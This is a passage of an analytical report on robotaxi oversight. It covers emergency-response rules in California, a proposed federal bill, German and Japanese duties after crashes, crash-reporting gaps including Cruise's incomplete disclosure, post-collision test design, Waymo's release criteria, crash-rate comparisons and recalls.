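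A week later, NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation and Waymo declined to comment, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). After the end of July, The Next Web reported that the problems remained. Officials in Austin and San Francisco had told NHTSA at a private meeting that Waymo's performance around emergencies was getting worse after improving earlier, according to a WIRED report summarised in Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*.

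NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has started work on performance standards for driverless vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017. These are longer-term measures and will not help fire crews soon.

### California's time limits

California already has binding rules. The main provisions of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks, and the DMV's detailed regulations were approved in April.

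| What the company must do | Time limit | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency phone line | 30 seconds | How soon the agent must solve the problem |
| Answer the voice link in the car | 30 seconds | The same |
| Tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes after an official's message | When the cars must be gone |
| Send the DMV a police notice of a violation | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority | Any fine |

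The person who answers the phone must know what all the company's cars are doing. That person must also be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These requirements are much better than the 30-second limit alone, which a call centre could meet by picking up and putting the caller on hold. A company must certify that it complies before it can renew its permit or extend it to new areas.

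California's regulations give a company two minutes to instruct its driverless cars to leave or avoid a restricted zone, but they only require it to send the instruction. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a stronger rule to the public, under which cars inside the zone must exit and no more may enter. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it changed its definition to match the law after commenters objected that the draft went further. A car at 25 mph covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that starts well outside the zone could reach the fire before the company has to tell it to turn back, and a car stuck in gridlock can't leave at all.

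The law on manual overrides also has gaps. A company whose cars have an override must make it available to police and firefighters, but the law does not mention ambulance crews who work for neither a police nor a fire department. If the Austin ambulance had been in California, its crew might still have had to wait for an officer. The company's guide may also have crews work "in concert with" remote staff, so an override that depends on someone answering the phone appears acceptable.

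Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The notice carries no fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. Koopman argues in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a large company anyway, and that what happens afterwards is what matters. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. Many notices about blocked fire engines would be good grounds for such limits.

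The state's planned penalty for blocking first responders applies only after 30 minutes. It would cover the 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco but not the three-minute delay in Austin, even though three minutes can decide whether someone with a gunshot wound survives. A threshold that long mainly punishes companies for failing to retrieve a car and gives them little reason to keep it out of the way.

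### A federal bill along the same lines

The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would extend much of California's approach to the rest of the country. Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from San Mateo, announced it in July 2026 and planned to introduce it two days later. KQED reports that the bill would require companies to supply response plans and run a 24-hour hotline for public officials. It would also create a process for closing areas to driverless cars and direct NHTSA to develop national emergency standards.

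National standards would be particularly useful if they made the procedures uniform. In a city with three robotaxi companies, a firefighter currently has to know three phone numbers and perhaps three ways to disable a car. Waymo says that it supports efforts to standardise how developers engage with first responders, but that statement does not endorse the bill. Mullin acknowledges that agencies will need more training, but the bill as announced provides no money for it.

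If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Who must stop and help when nobody is driving

After a crash that injures someone, California requires the driver to stop at once, give identifying details and provide reasonable assistance. That includes arranging transport to a doctor or hospital if the injured person clearly needs it or asks for it. But a robotaxi on a trip has no driver under the DMV's regulations, which define a driver as a person in physical control of the car when it is not in autonomous mode.

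Under California law, the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat is the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. Under the DMV's rules, a passenger "does not engage the technology", so the operator is presumably the company or one of its employees rather than the customer who taps a button to start the ride. But the duty to help falls on the driver, and Assembly Bill 1777 does not transfer it to the operator.

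California regulates how companies prepare for a crash. To get a permit for commercial service, a company must describe how it will support passengers and other people after a crash, and its cars must be able to show the owner's or operator's details. A company could meet both requirements and still fail to follow its plan when a crash happens.

Germany and Japan each give duties to a particular person.

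| | Who is responsible | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody named; probably the company, as operator | No specific duty to help an injured person |
| Germany | A "technical supervisor", who can be remote | Contact the occupants immediately once the car reaches a minimal risk condition, and start measures to protect traffic |
| Japan | A supervisor appointed by the service | After a crash, alert the fire service, send staff to the scene and report to the police |

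Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving focuses on the people in the car and the surrounding traffic. A pedestrian who is run over has to rely on the general criminal law, which requires anyone to help in an accident if help is necessary and they can reasonably give it. This duty arguably applies to a remote supervisor who sees an injured person on a screen, since they can at least call an ambulance, but lawmakers could have made that clear.

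Japan's rules, in force since April 2023, suit driverless cars better because they split the driver's old duty into tasks that people elsewhere can do. The fire service runs Japan's ambulances, so alerting it brings medical help. The company's staff will often arrive after the ambulance, but they can protect the scene and remove the car, which San Francisco's first responders had to do during the blackout.

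A similar duty would require little change from Waymo, which has told its riders that it will contact emergency services and send its roadside team after a collision. In Santa Monica, its agent did call 911. A legal duty would require every company to give the same protection to an injured pedestrian, who never agreed to Waymo's terms.

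## What companies must report and what stays unknown

Waymo had to tell federal regulators about the Santa Monica collision because its car had hit a pedestrian. It didn't have to tell them about the man in the trunk, because there was no crash. American robotaxi companies report mainly to NHTSA and, in California, to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

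| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Main contents | Limits on what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, serious crash | Death, hospital treatment, air bag, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person hit | 5 days | Damage, injuries, the car's movement before the crash, narrative | Companies can ask to withhold the narrative and two other items |
| NHTSA, lesser crash | Damage over $1,000, or less if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle | 15th of the next month | The same | The same |
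| DMV, crash | The same crashes, in California | The same | The full federal report | No duty to publish in the reporting rules |
| DMV, immobilisation | A driverless car stuck in a lane until someone retrieves or drives it | Quarterly | Length of stop, efforts to move the car, effect on emergency crews | No duty to publish in the reporting rules |
| CPUC, incidents and stoppages | Collisions, citations, complaints, harassment, assaults, and cars stopped when they should be moving | About a month after each quarter | For incidents: time, place, vehicle, type and any payout | Companies can redact cells they claim are confidential |

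### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, injury, death or property damage. The company must report the crash if the vehicle's automated driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The five-day reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story, even if it has not verified the facts. Before June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

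NHTSA publishes the reports every month without personal details. Companies can also ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative, which is a free-text account of the crash. The narrative matters most for learning what a car did after hitting someone. Companies must update NHTSA if they learn something new about how the car was moving before a crash, but the list of items to update has no separate entry for how it moved afterwards. If a car dragged someone, that would therefore probably appear only in the narrative, which the company can ask to keep confidential.

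A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected proposals to add near misses, total mileage and independent checks of the reports. It argues that more data would burden companies and that extra checks would delay the early warning of defects that the agency wants.

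### What California adds

The California DMV requires companies to submit the full federal crash report, even if NHTSA abolishes its own reporting order. The department can also demand video and sensor data, but companies only have to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's car began dragging the woman less than two seconds after hitting her, so the rule would not cover the dragging.

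Until this year, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) knew about immobilised driverless cars only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies' first quarterly reports on these cars were due by 30 September under the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

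The definition of an immobilisation leaves out cars that get moving again with remote advice. During San Francisco's December 2025 blackout, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. People retrieved cars at least 63 times, so as few as 4 per cent of those stops might have counted as immobilisations.

The CPUC collects the widest range of information. Companies used to send it quarterly totals, but its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires a separate entry for each incident. The commission reasoned that complaints and citations might reveal a problem before someone gets hurt.

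Much of this information may never become public. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of every quarterly report on its commercial service since the first, which covered spring 2022. In August 2026, the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* still listed all those claims as under review. The redactions stay in place during the review, so the redacted information will remain hidden unless the commission rejects the claims.

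### What a crash report from Miami Beach leaves out

In July 2026, a Waymo in Miami Beach was yielding to a pedestrian and stopped as a human-driven car pulled out from the opposite kerb. That car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into the front of the stationary Waymo. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces the narrative that Waymo sent to NHTSA.

| | What Waymo reported | What it left out |
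|---|---|---|
| The person | A cyclist fell and went to hospital with serious injuries | Where the cyclist landed, and whether they were touching the Waymo |
| The car's action | It had stopped before the bicycle hit it, with the ADS on | Whether it detected the cyclist on the ground, how long it stayed still and who decided it could move |
| The aftermath | No damage | Who called the ambulance, what remote staff saw and whether a rider was aboard |

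The crash began much like Cruise's, with a human driver knocking someone towards a driverless car. Waymo's car was stationary, so it did not cause the impact. But the narrative ends at the point where the Cruise car went wrong, so readers cannot tell whether Waymo's car waited until somebody had checked that the cyclist was clear.

The public copy also omits the exact day and the street names, which makes it harder to find a police report or a witness. When reporters can identify a crash, they sometimes supply the missing details. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* compares accounts of a Los Angeles crash later that month. Waymo reported injuries to a pedestrian and two of its riders, while police told a television station that a woman was critically hurt and four other people were treated at the scene.

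### How Cruise informed regulators

A company can also know what its car did after a crash and fail to explain it. By the morning of 3 October 2023, more than 100 Cruise employees, including people who briefed officials that day, knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise filed with the CPUC. Those giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and answer questions about it.

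In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud, because they assumed officials would see it and ask. They sent NHTSA a complete copy within hours, and say they discussed the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies. Reporters saw only a version that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

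The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to show the full video but had concentrated on telling everyone that the human driver had caused the crash. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Its forensic review could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV, so its conclusion about Cruise's intentions rests largely on evidence from Cruise's side.

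Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objects that Quinn Emanuel left out information about General Motors, which was also the firm's client. Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA only after consulting General Motors and at its urging, but Quinn Emanuel gave no names or details of those discussions. The omission is serious because someone evidently recognised that the earlier reports were inadequate, and other companies could learn from how that happened.

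Smith considers Cruise's treatment of the press the worst part of the affair. The company chose not to correct its first public statement after learning about the dragging, and he argues that the omission then became deliberate. He also criticises the redactions in Exponent's technical analysis, which hide even how many exterior views the car's cameras could capture.

In 2024, Cruise faced three penalties totaling about $2.1 million. The CPUC fined it $112,500 in June, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September for crash reports that omitted the dragging. In November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing the permit was probably a much heavier penalty, because Cruise never got it back.

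### Which events would reach a regulator

The table applies the current rules to four California events, including those that happened before some of the rules took effect.

| Event | NHTSA | California DMV | CPUC | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in the trunk | No, because there was no crash | No | If the customer complained | Customer's video |
| Sleeping rider in a parked car | No | No | No obvious category | Rider, city officials and journalists |
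| Sherman Watson's blocked car | Perhaps, because of the broken windshield | If someone had to retrieve or drive the car | Yes, as a stoppage, and as an assault if he reported one | Rider's account |
| Toddler's fall in Noe Valley | No, because there was no contact | If a police officer issued a notice | If her father complained | Father's account |

NHTSA's definition of a crash covers an impact between a vehicle and a pedestrian that damages property, but the order doesn't specify whether a deliberate attack counts, so Watson's case is uncertain. A car that gently bumps a pedestrian may also fall outside the federal rules, because the contact doesn't meet the definition unless someone alleges an injury or damage.

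California's new reports on hard braking would not cover the near miss in Noe Valley either, because they apply only to vehicles operating under test permits on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

Most of these events can therefore reach regulators only through a complaint to the company. A rider who wakes up embarrassed is unlikely to complain, and so is a stowaway whom staff find and remove before the next trip. Regulators may hear least about the events that companies handle well, although other operators could learn a lot from those events.

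The DMV can now demand information from a company after a credible report, such as a video, from the public or on a public platform. It can suspend the company's permit for giving misleading answers. But the rules don't require the DMV to publish the answers.

Outside California, the public may depend even more on videos and local officials. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin, there was no crash to report to NHTSA. In California, the same event would count as an immobilisation because a police officer had to drive the car away.

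### Why rates are hard to calculate

To calculate how often something happens, a researcher needs the number of events and the number of opportunities for them to happen. For unexpected people, the first number is usually unknown. If k cases become public, q is the share of all cases that become public, and E is the number of trips, then

true rate = k/(qE)

Suppose the public learns of four stowaways in 25 million trips, roughly a year of Waymo's service. The true rate is one in about 3 million trips if half of all stowaways become public, but one in 62,500 if only one in 100 does. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer, because the share that becomes public is unknown.

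News interest also changes q over time. Imagine 20 attacks on occupied cars in one year, of which journalists report one in five. The next year, trips double and attacks rise to 40, but journalists report only one in 20 because the story is no longer new. The public count falls from four to two, even though the rate of attacks per trip has not changed.

The number of opportunities for encounters with unexpected people is also uncertain. NHTSA does not routinely collect mileage, so for most states researchers depend on what companies publish. California collects data on trips and miles, but companies sometimes correct their figures. In February 2026, for example, Zoox revised its passenger counts for two quarters of 2025.

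Incident rates also depend on which miles a researcher counts. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, but only 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly. Dividing attacks on riders by all miles, rather than miles with passengers, would make the rate look about half as high. For stowaways, the number of times a trunk or door was left open would be a better measure than miles, but no regulator collects it.

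Crash counts are more reliable because reporting is compulsory, and companies use them to compare their cars with human drivers. But NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025, so a fall in reports since then may not mean fewer crashes. NHTSA also said that companies had sometimes confused fully automated systems with driver assistance in earlier reports.

### Why companies disclose so little

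Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and two industry groups told the California Public Utilities Commission that fuller reports on pilot services would be burdensome, especially for companies that had not yet begun commercial service. The commission partly agreed and kept the simpler reports for pilots with no more than 300 passenger trips a quarter.

That argument is weak for a large company. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours, including a lawyer's review. If Waymo had 100 emergency calls a week about sleeping riders, full reports on all of them would take about five people working full time. A quarterly total would take far less work, because rider support already sorts its cases by type.

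Companies also worry that people will misread the numbers, as Waymo told Senator Markey. Waymo has distinguished between receiving remote help during a stop and needing it to proceed. The concern is reasonable, and a company that is the only one to publish its problems may look worse than a rival that hides them. That is a reason to require every company to publish the same figures, with enough context to interpret them.

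Companies can also claim confidentiality to protect commercial secrets. Detailed sensor data could help a competitor, but a count of stowaways seems unlikely to. In January 2026, Waymo claimed that its data on stopped cars were confidential, then disclosed them in one CPUC proceeding while reserving the right to keep similar figures secret elsewhere. Disclosure was the company's choice, so the public cannot rely on getting the same figures again.

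Privacy is a better reason to withhold individual records, because the time and place of a medical emergency could identify the rider even without a name. Regulators could instead publish quarterly totals for stowaways, unresponsive riders, attacks on occupied cars, and people found under or against a vehicle. For each category, companies could report how often software, staff or a member of the public noticed first, how long staff took to respond, how often the car moved before anyone had checked, and how many people were hurt.

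## How the responses are tested before and after deployment

Incident reports reveal a fault only after someone has encountered it, so developers test the whole system in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads to find faults earlier.

### Simulation, closed courses and public roads

In a simulation, the real driving software controls a virtual car, and engineers can repeat an event thousands of times with small changes. On a closed course, which is private ground, a real car meets dummies, actors and props. Unexpected events happen on their own on public roads, but a developer cannot arrange for a stranger to be run over or attacked, so it has to wait for such events and study the recordings.

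| Event | Simulation | Closed course | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person under the car | Thousands of body positions, if the model of the close-range sensors is accurate | What the real sensors detect of a dummy | Very few cases, each with full recordings |
| Stranger aboard | The software's logic, such as what it does after a rider leaves the trunk open | Whether the car notices an employee hiding inside | Whether checks still work in a dirty, busy car |
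| Hostile crowd | How the car steers around people who follow a script | How the car and staff cope with actors | How angry people really behave |

A stowaway is the easiest of these events to stage. An employee climbs into the trunk, a colleague shuts it, and the team checks whether the car accepts its next customer. A few such tests before December 2025 would probably have exposed the weakness that let a man ride to a pickup in a Waymo's trunk.

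Responses to crowds are the hardest to test because a simulated attacker follows a script, while a real one watches the car and adapts, like the man in Denver who pens Waymos in with traffic cones. In staged tests, actors can improvise, but they don't smash windows, and the employee in the back seat knows that nobody will hurt her.

### A test of what the car does after contact

A person under the car falls between these two cases. Testers can use dummies to stage this event safely, but it can happen in many ways. One reasonable test design would vary four factors.

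| What varies | Settings | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Point of impact | Front, left, right, rear | Cruise's software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact |
| Person's position afterwards | Under the front, between the axles, beside a front wheel, beside a rear wheel, well clear | Zoox's software could lose track of someone lying beside the vehicle |
| Sensor loss | None, one close-range camera, the lidar, all tracking of the person | Cruise's tracker lost the woman just before contact |
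| Road | Middle lane, kerb lane, freeway lane | The reasons for clearing the lane differ |

These settings make 240 combinations. The car passes if it does not move until its software or a member of staff has confirmed that the space beneath and around it is clear. The score should depend on the evidence the car had, whatever the outcome. The Zoox robotaxi that drove off beside a fallen scooter rider would fail this test, though it would have passed one that counted only new injuries.

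The runs in which the person ends up well clear of the car test for excessive caution. Without them, a car that never moved again would get a perfect score. In these runs, testers should also record how long the car takes to set off after someone confirms that the way is clear.

Three more complications are worth testing: the car is stationary when the person hits it, the map shows the edge of the lane in the wrong place, or a remote agent wrongly says that nobody is there. Testing every existing combination with and without each complication raises the total to 1,920. At 15 minutes a run, running each combination once on one track would take 480 hours, or 12 working weeks.

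Engineers often save time by choosing test runs so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. About 20 runs would cover every pair in the original 240 combinations. But several things went wrong together in the Cruise crash, and runs chosen only to cover pairs could easily miss such a combination. It would be better to simulate every combination, then repeat the failures and near failures on a test track, along with reconstructions of real crashes.

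The dummy matters too. One that always lies flat would never have reproduced the raised leg that misled Cruise's software.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a car fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small p, that gives

p ≈ 3/n

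because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure raises that number to about 4,700, and if engineers then change the software, much of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

How rarely cars must move too early after a crash depends on how often they hit people. On its safety data page, Waymo counts seven crashes with injured pedestrians in 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. At 6 million miles a week, that is about eight a year. If the cars moved too early after 1 in 100 of these crashes, this would happen about once in 12 years, or once in two and a half years with a fleet five times as large. At 1 in 1,000, it would happen about once in 25 years with the larger fleet. Milder contacts and collisions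 with unidentified objects would add more cases.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore a sensible target, and 3,000 track runs would take 750 hours. That is a lot of work, but a company with thousands of cars has ample resources for it.

A simulator can complete 3,000 runs much faster than a test track, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation is accurate. The real car's failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus the share of cases in which the simulated car passes but the real one would fail. To estimate that share, engineers have to run the same cases in simulation and on a track and compare the results. If 300 paired runs produce no such case, the share could still be about 1 per cent, so even a million simulations without a failure can't show that the real car's failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 paired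 runs, as many as it would take to test the car directly.

Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality somewhat by checking parts of the simulator separately, such as how laser pulses reflect from clothing. Even so, simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving there are none. If engineers can repeat a simulated failure on the track, the failure is real, even if the simulation was crude.

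The trials must also resemble road conditions, because three thousand runs with an adult dummy in daylight provide little evidence of how a vehicle will respond to a child at night.

### What Waymo checks before a release

Waymo has published more than most developers about how it decides that new software is ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025), written by nine Waymo employees, sets out twelve criteria that the company uses. It builds on methods Waymo described in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Six of the criteria are most relevant to unexpected people.

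| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, inadequate design and foreseeable misuse | Stowaways, tampering, a dangerous pullover |
| Collision avoidance testing | Whether the ADS avoids conflicts that others start, and how severe any collision is, compared with a model driver | Late reactions to a pedestrian, up to the impact |
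| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing, and cars that staff have to retrieve | Cars that block a street or an ambulance |
| Interactions with vulnerable road users | Behaviour very close to pedestrians, cyclists and similar people | Movement beside someone who has fallen |
| High-severity assessment | Foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury | A second injury after the first impact |
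| Field safety | New risks that emerge in service | The first case of almost anything |

The other six cover cybersecurity, verification of requirements, predicted collision rates, traffic rules, the handling of software bugs and the management of known risks.

None of the twelve criteria explicitly covers what a car does after a collision, though several could include it, especially system safety, which applies to the support teams as well as the software. But Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo requires a car to stay still when a person is under it, or how often it must succeed in doing so.

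The criteria include one for stopping too much, called impeded progress, which sets target rates for delays to other vehicles, but none for moving too soon. A stop that protects someone presumably doesn't count as improper, but engineers with a target only for excessive stopping may gradually favour keeping traffic moving. A thirteenth criterion, for improper movement near people, would correct this imbalance.

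A new software release passes through three levels of review. A specialist responsible for each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders recommends whether to approve it, and a Safety Board decides. The board can cap the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage among cities and introduce the software gradually. No single criterion formally outweighs the rest, but Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

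A gradual rollout is good at catching common faults but nearly useless for checking what a car does after hitting somebody, because such crashes are so rare. With one pedestrian injury crash in about 39 million miles, even a week of driving by the whole fleet has only a 14 per cent chance of including one. The car's response after a collision therefore has to be checked in staged tests.

### Safety cases and standards

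Waymo uses a document called a safety case to argue that its twelve criteria are reasonable and that it applies them. A team that does not run the tests writes the document, the people who run them check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This guards against wishful thinking by one team, but they all work for the same company.

Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. The closest thing to an agreed standard in the United States is UL 4600, a voluntary standard for safety cases whose drafting Koopman led. It lists topics a developer must address, including occupants, people outside the vehicle, misuse and the role of staff in safety. A developer following it would have to explain how its cars treat someone lying underneath, but could choose its own evidence because the standard does not prescribe a test or a passing score.

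Regulation 2022/1426, the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, is more specific. It requires the automated driving system (ADS) to aim to stop after an accident and reach a minimal risk condition. The car may resume normal driving only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that it is in a safe state to operate. But a car can be in working order with a person beneath it, and cars often reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over. A careless reading of the rule could therefore lead a car to pull over with someone underneath, the manoeuvre that injured the woman in San Francisco.

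United Nations guidance on validating automated driving recommends combining simulation, track tests and road tests with audits of the developer and monitoring in service, and governments later drew up a global regulation on that basis. This combination suits encounters with unexpected people well because audits can cover remote staff, whom track tests leave out. Its value depends on which scenarios regulators choose, since a car could pass tests that all end at the moment of impact and still drag someone afterward.

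### Testing the staff

Before a release, Waymo also reviews whether its operations and incident management are ready to support the new software, according to Favarò and colleagues, but their paper does not describe those reviews. Waymo's agents already take regular tests, but an agent who knows they are being tested pays closer attention than one six hours into a night shift.

Airports test screeners with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images they check and measures how many they catch. A robotaxi company could test its agents the same way, by adding staged pictures of a stowaway, or of a foot beside a wheel, to their normal work. The staged pictures would also keep agents looking for stowaways, which are so rare that most agents will never see a real one. An agent who catches 300 out of 300 staged pictures probably misses fewer than 1 in 100 of that kind.

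Supervisors can audit recordings of real calls involving sleeping riders. They should choose the calls at random, because complaints come mostly from riders who woke up annoyed. They should also report the longest delays, since a rider who waits a long time may be in cardiac arrest and the average can obscure that wait. If 99 riders get a decision in two minutes and one waits an hour, the average is still under three minutes.

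A drill should then test the agent's whole task. An employee lies motionless in the back of a car at the end of a trip, and the agent, who doesn't know it is a drill, has to decide whether to call for help. The call must go to a test line or to a dispatcher who has agreed to take part, so that no real ambulance is sent. A harder version would mix one call about a person under a car with a thousand routine requests, since Waymo's phone lines coped badly with a surge during San Francisco's blackout.

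Emergency crews need exercises of their own, because attendance at a training session is a poor measure of what they can do at night with an unfamiliar car. In a useful exercise, a crew would find a dummy under a robotaxi, and observers would time how long the crew took to make sure the car could not move. The crew should then repeat the exercise with the company's phone line dead. If the crew cannot immobilise the car without the company's help, the guide needs rewriting.

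### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The best-known evidence on robotaxi safety comes from ordinary driving. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million miles with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. It adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive. For crashes with any injury, it also adjusts the human rates for crashes that people never report to the police.

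| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The differences are far too large to be chance, but the city figures need more care because some cover far fewer miles. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its true rate at 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15, which is strong evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Atlanta also had none, but in only 8.6 million miles, so the upper limit there is 0.35. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record is only weak evidence of a lower rate.

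In an independent study, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, read Waymo's crash narratives and picked out the crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers had in four cities. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent.

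The reduction in crashes compared with human drivers ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin the cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers, on a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable. It also objects that human drivers are far too low a standard, which is a fair argument against calling the cars safe enough but doesn't weaken the finding that they crash less.

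The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions two other limits. The study covers no freeways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes, and robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are aboard to be hurt. Empty cars matter little for the pedestrian result, which is one of the most convincing in the comparison because pedestrians are just as exposed whether or not the car has a rider.

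Waymo's crash comparison still measures little of how a robotaxi responds to people its driving task doesn't cover. Finding a sleeping rider or a man in the trunk doesn't count as a crash. The comparison also excludes cars waiting in legal parking spaces. A pedestrian crash counts once however the car behaves afterwards, so the Cruise crash would have added one to the pedestrian total whether or not the car had dragged the woman.

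Seven cases would be too few to judge how reliably Waymo's cars stay still afterwards. Even if the cars had done so properly in all seven, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on their failure rate would be about 35 per cent.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) pools the crashes that every company has reported to NHTSA and compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. The comparison needs no mileage data because it looks only at crashes that have already happened. Researchers could use the same approach to study what cars do after a collision with a person, by measuring the share of these collisions in which the car moved before anyone had checked. They would need the details that companies now leave out of their crash narratives.

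### Recalls and whether fixes hold

When a fault appears in deployed cars, the company recalls the software, usually by updating its own cars. Cruise and Zoox both did this after their cars moved while people were close by, but there was too little evidence afterward to show how well the repairs worked. Waymo's recalls for other faults provide better evidence because its fleet kept driving.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 began with an update meant to improve the software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because the ADS classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

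Waymo had deployed the release widely by mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then. Nobody was hurt, but neither the checks before release nor the gradual rollout had caught the fault.

Violations continued after the correction. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the work was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). At least one of the later cases in Austin followed a wrong answer from a remote agent, which no change to the car's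 predictions would have prevented.

Later changes may have worked better. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between then and November, and at the autumn 2025 rate, Waymo would have received more than 30 citations in that time. Citations depend on someone seeing the car, so NHTSA should also check the company's own recordings.

Construction zones are a worse case. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* lists 13 entries into closed freeway lanes in spring 2026, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June to correct the problem. Its cars then drove into closed lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety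 Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Without the number of freeway miles, nobody outside Waymo can say whether the June repair reduced the rate. The 13 spring entries are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only three days, and seven cars making the same mistake in the same place are closer to one failure than seven. But the repair clearly did not solve the problem. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles without a new remedy ready, and for now it keeps them off freeways.

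In May, after an empty car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo had also tightened its maps and weather restrictions as part of a recall of 3,791 vehicles, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Such restrictions are a sound temporary measure when the danger is limited to certain places or weather, but they don't protect someone under a car, because a taxi service cannot avoid streets with people in them.

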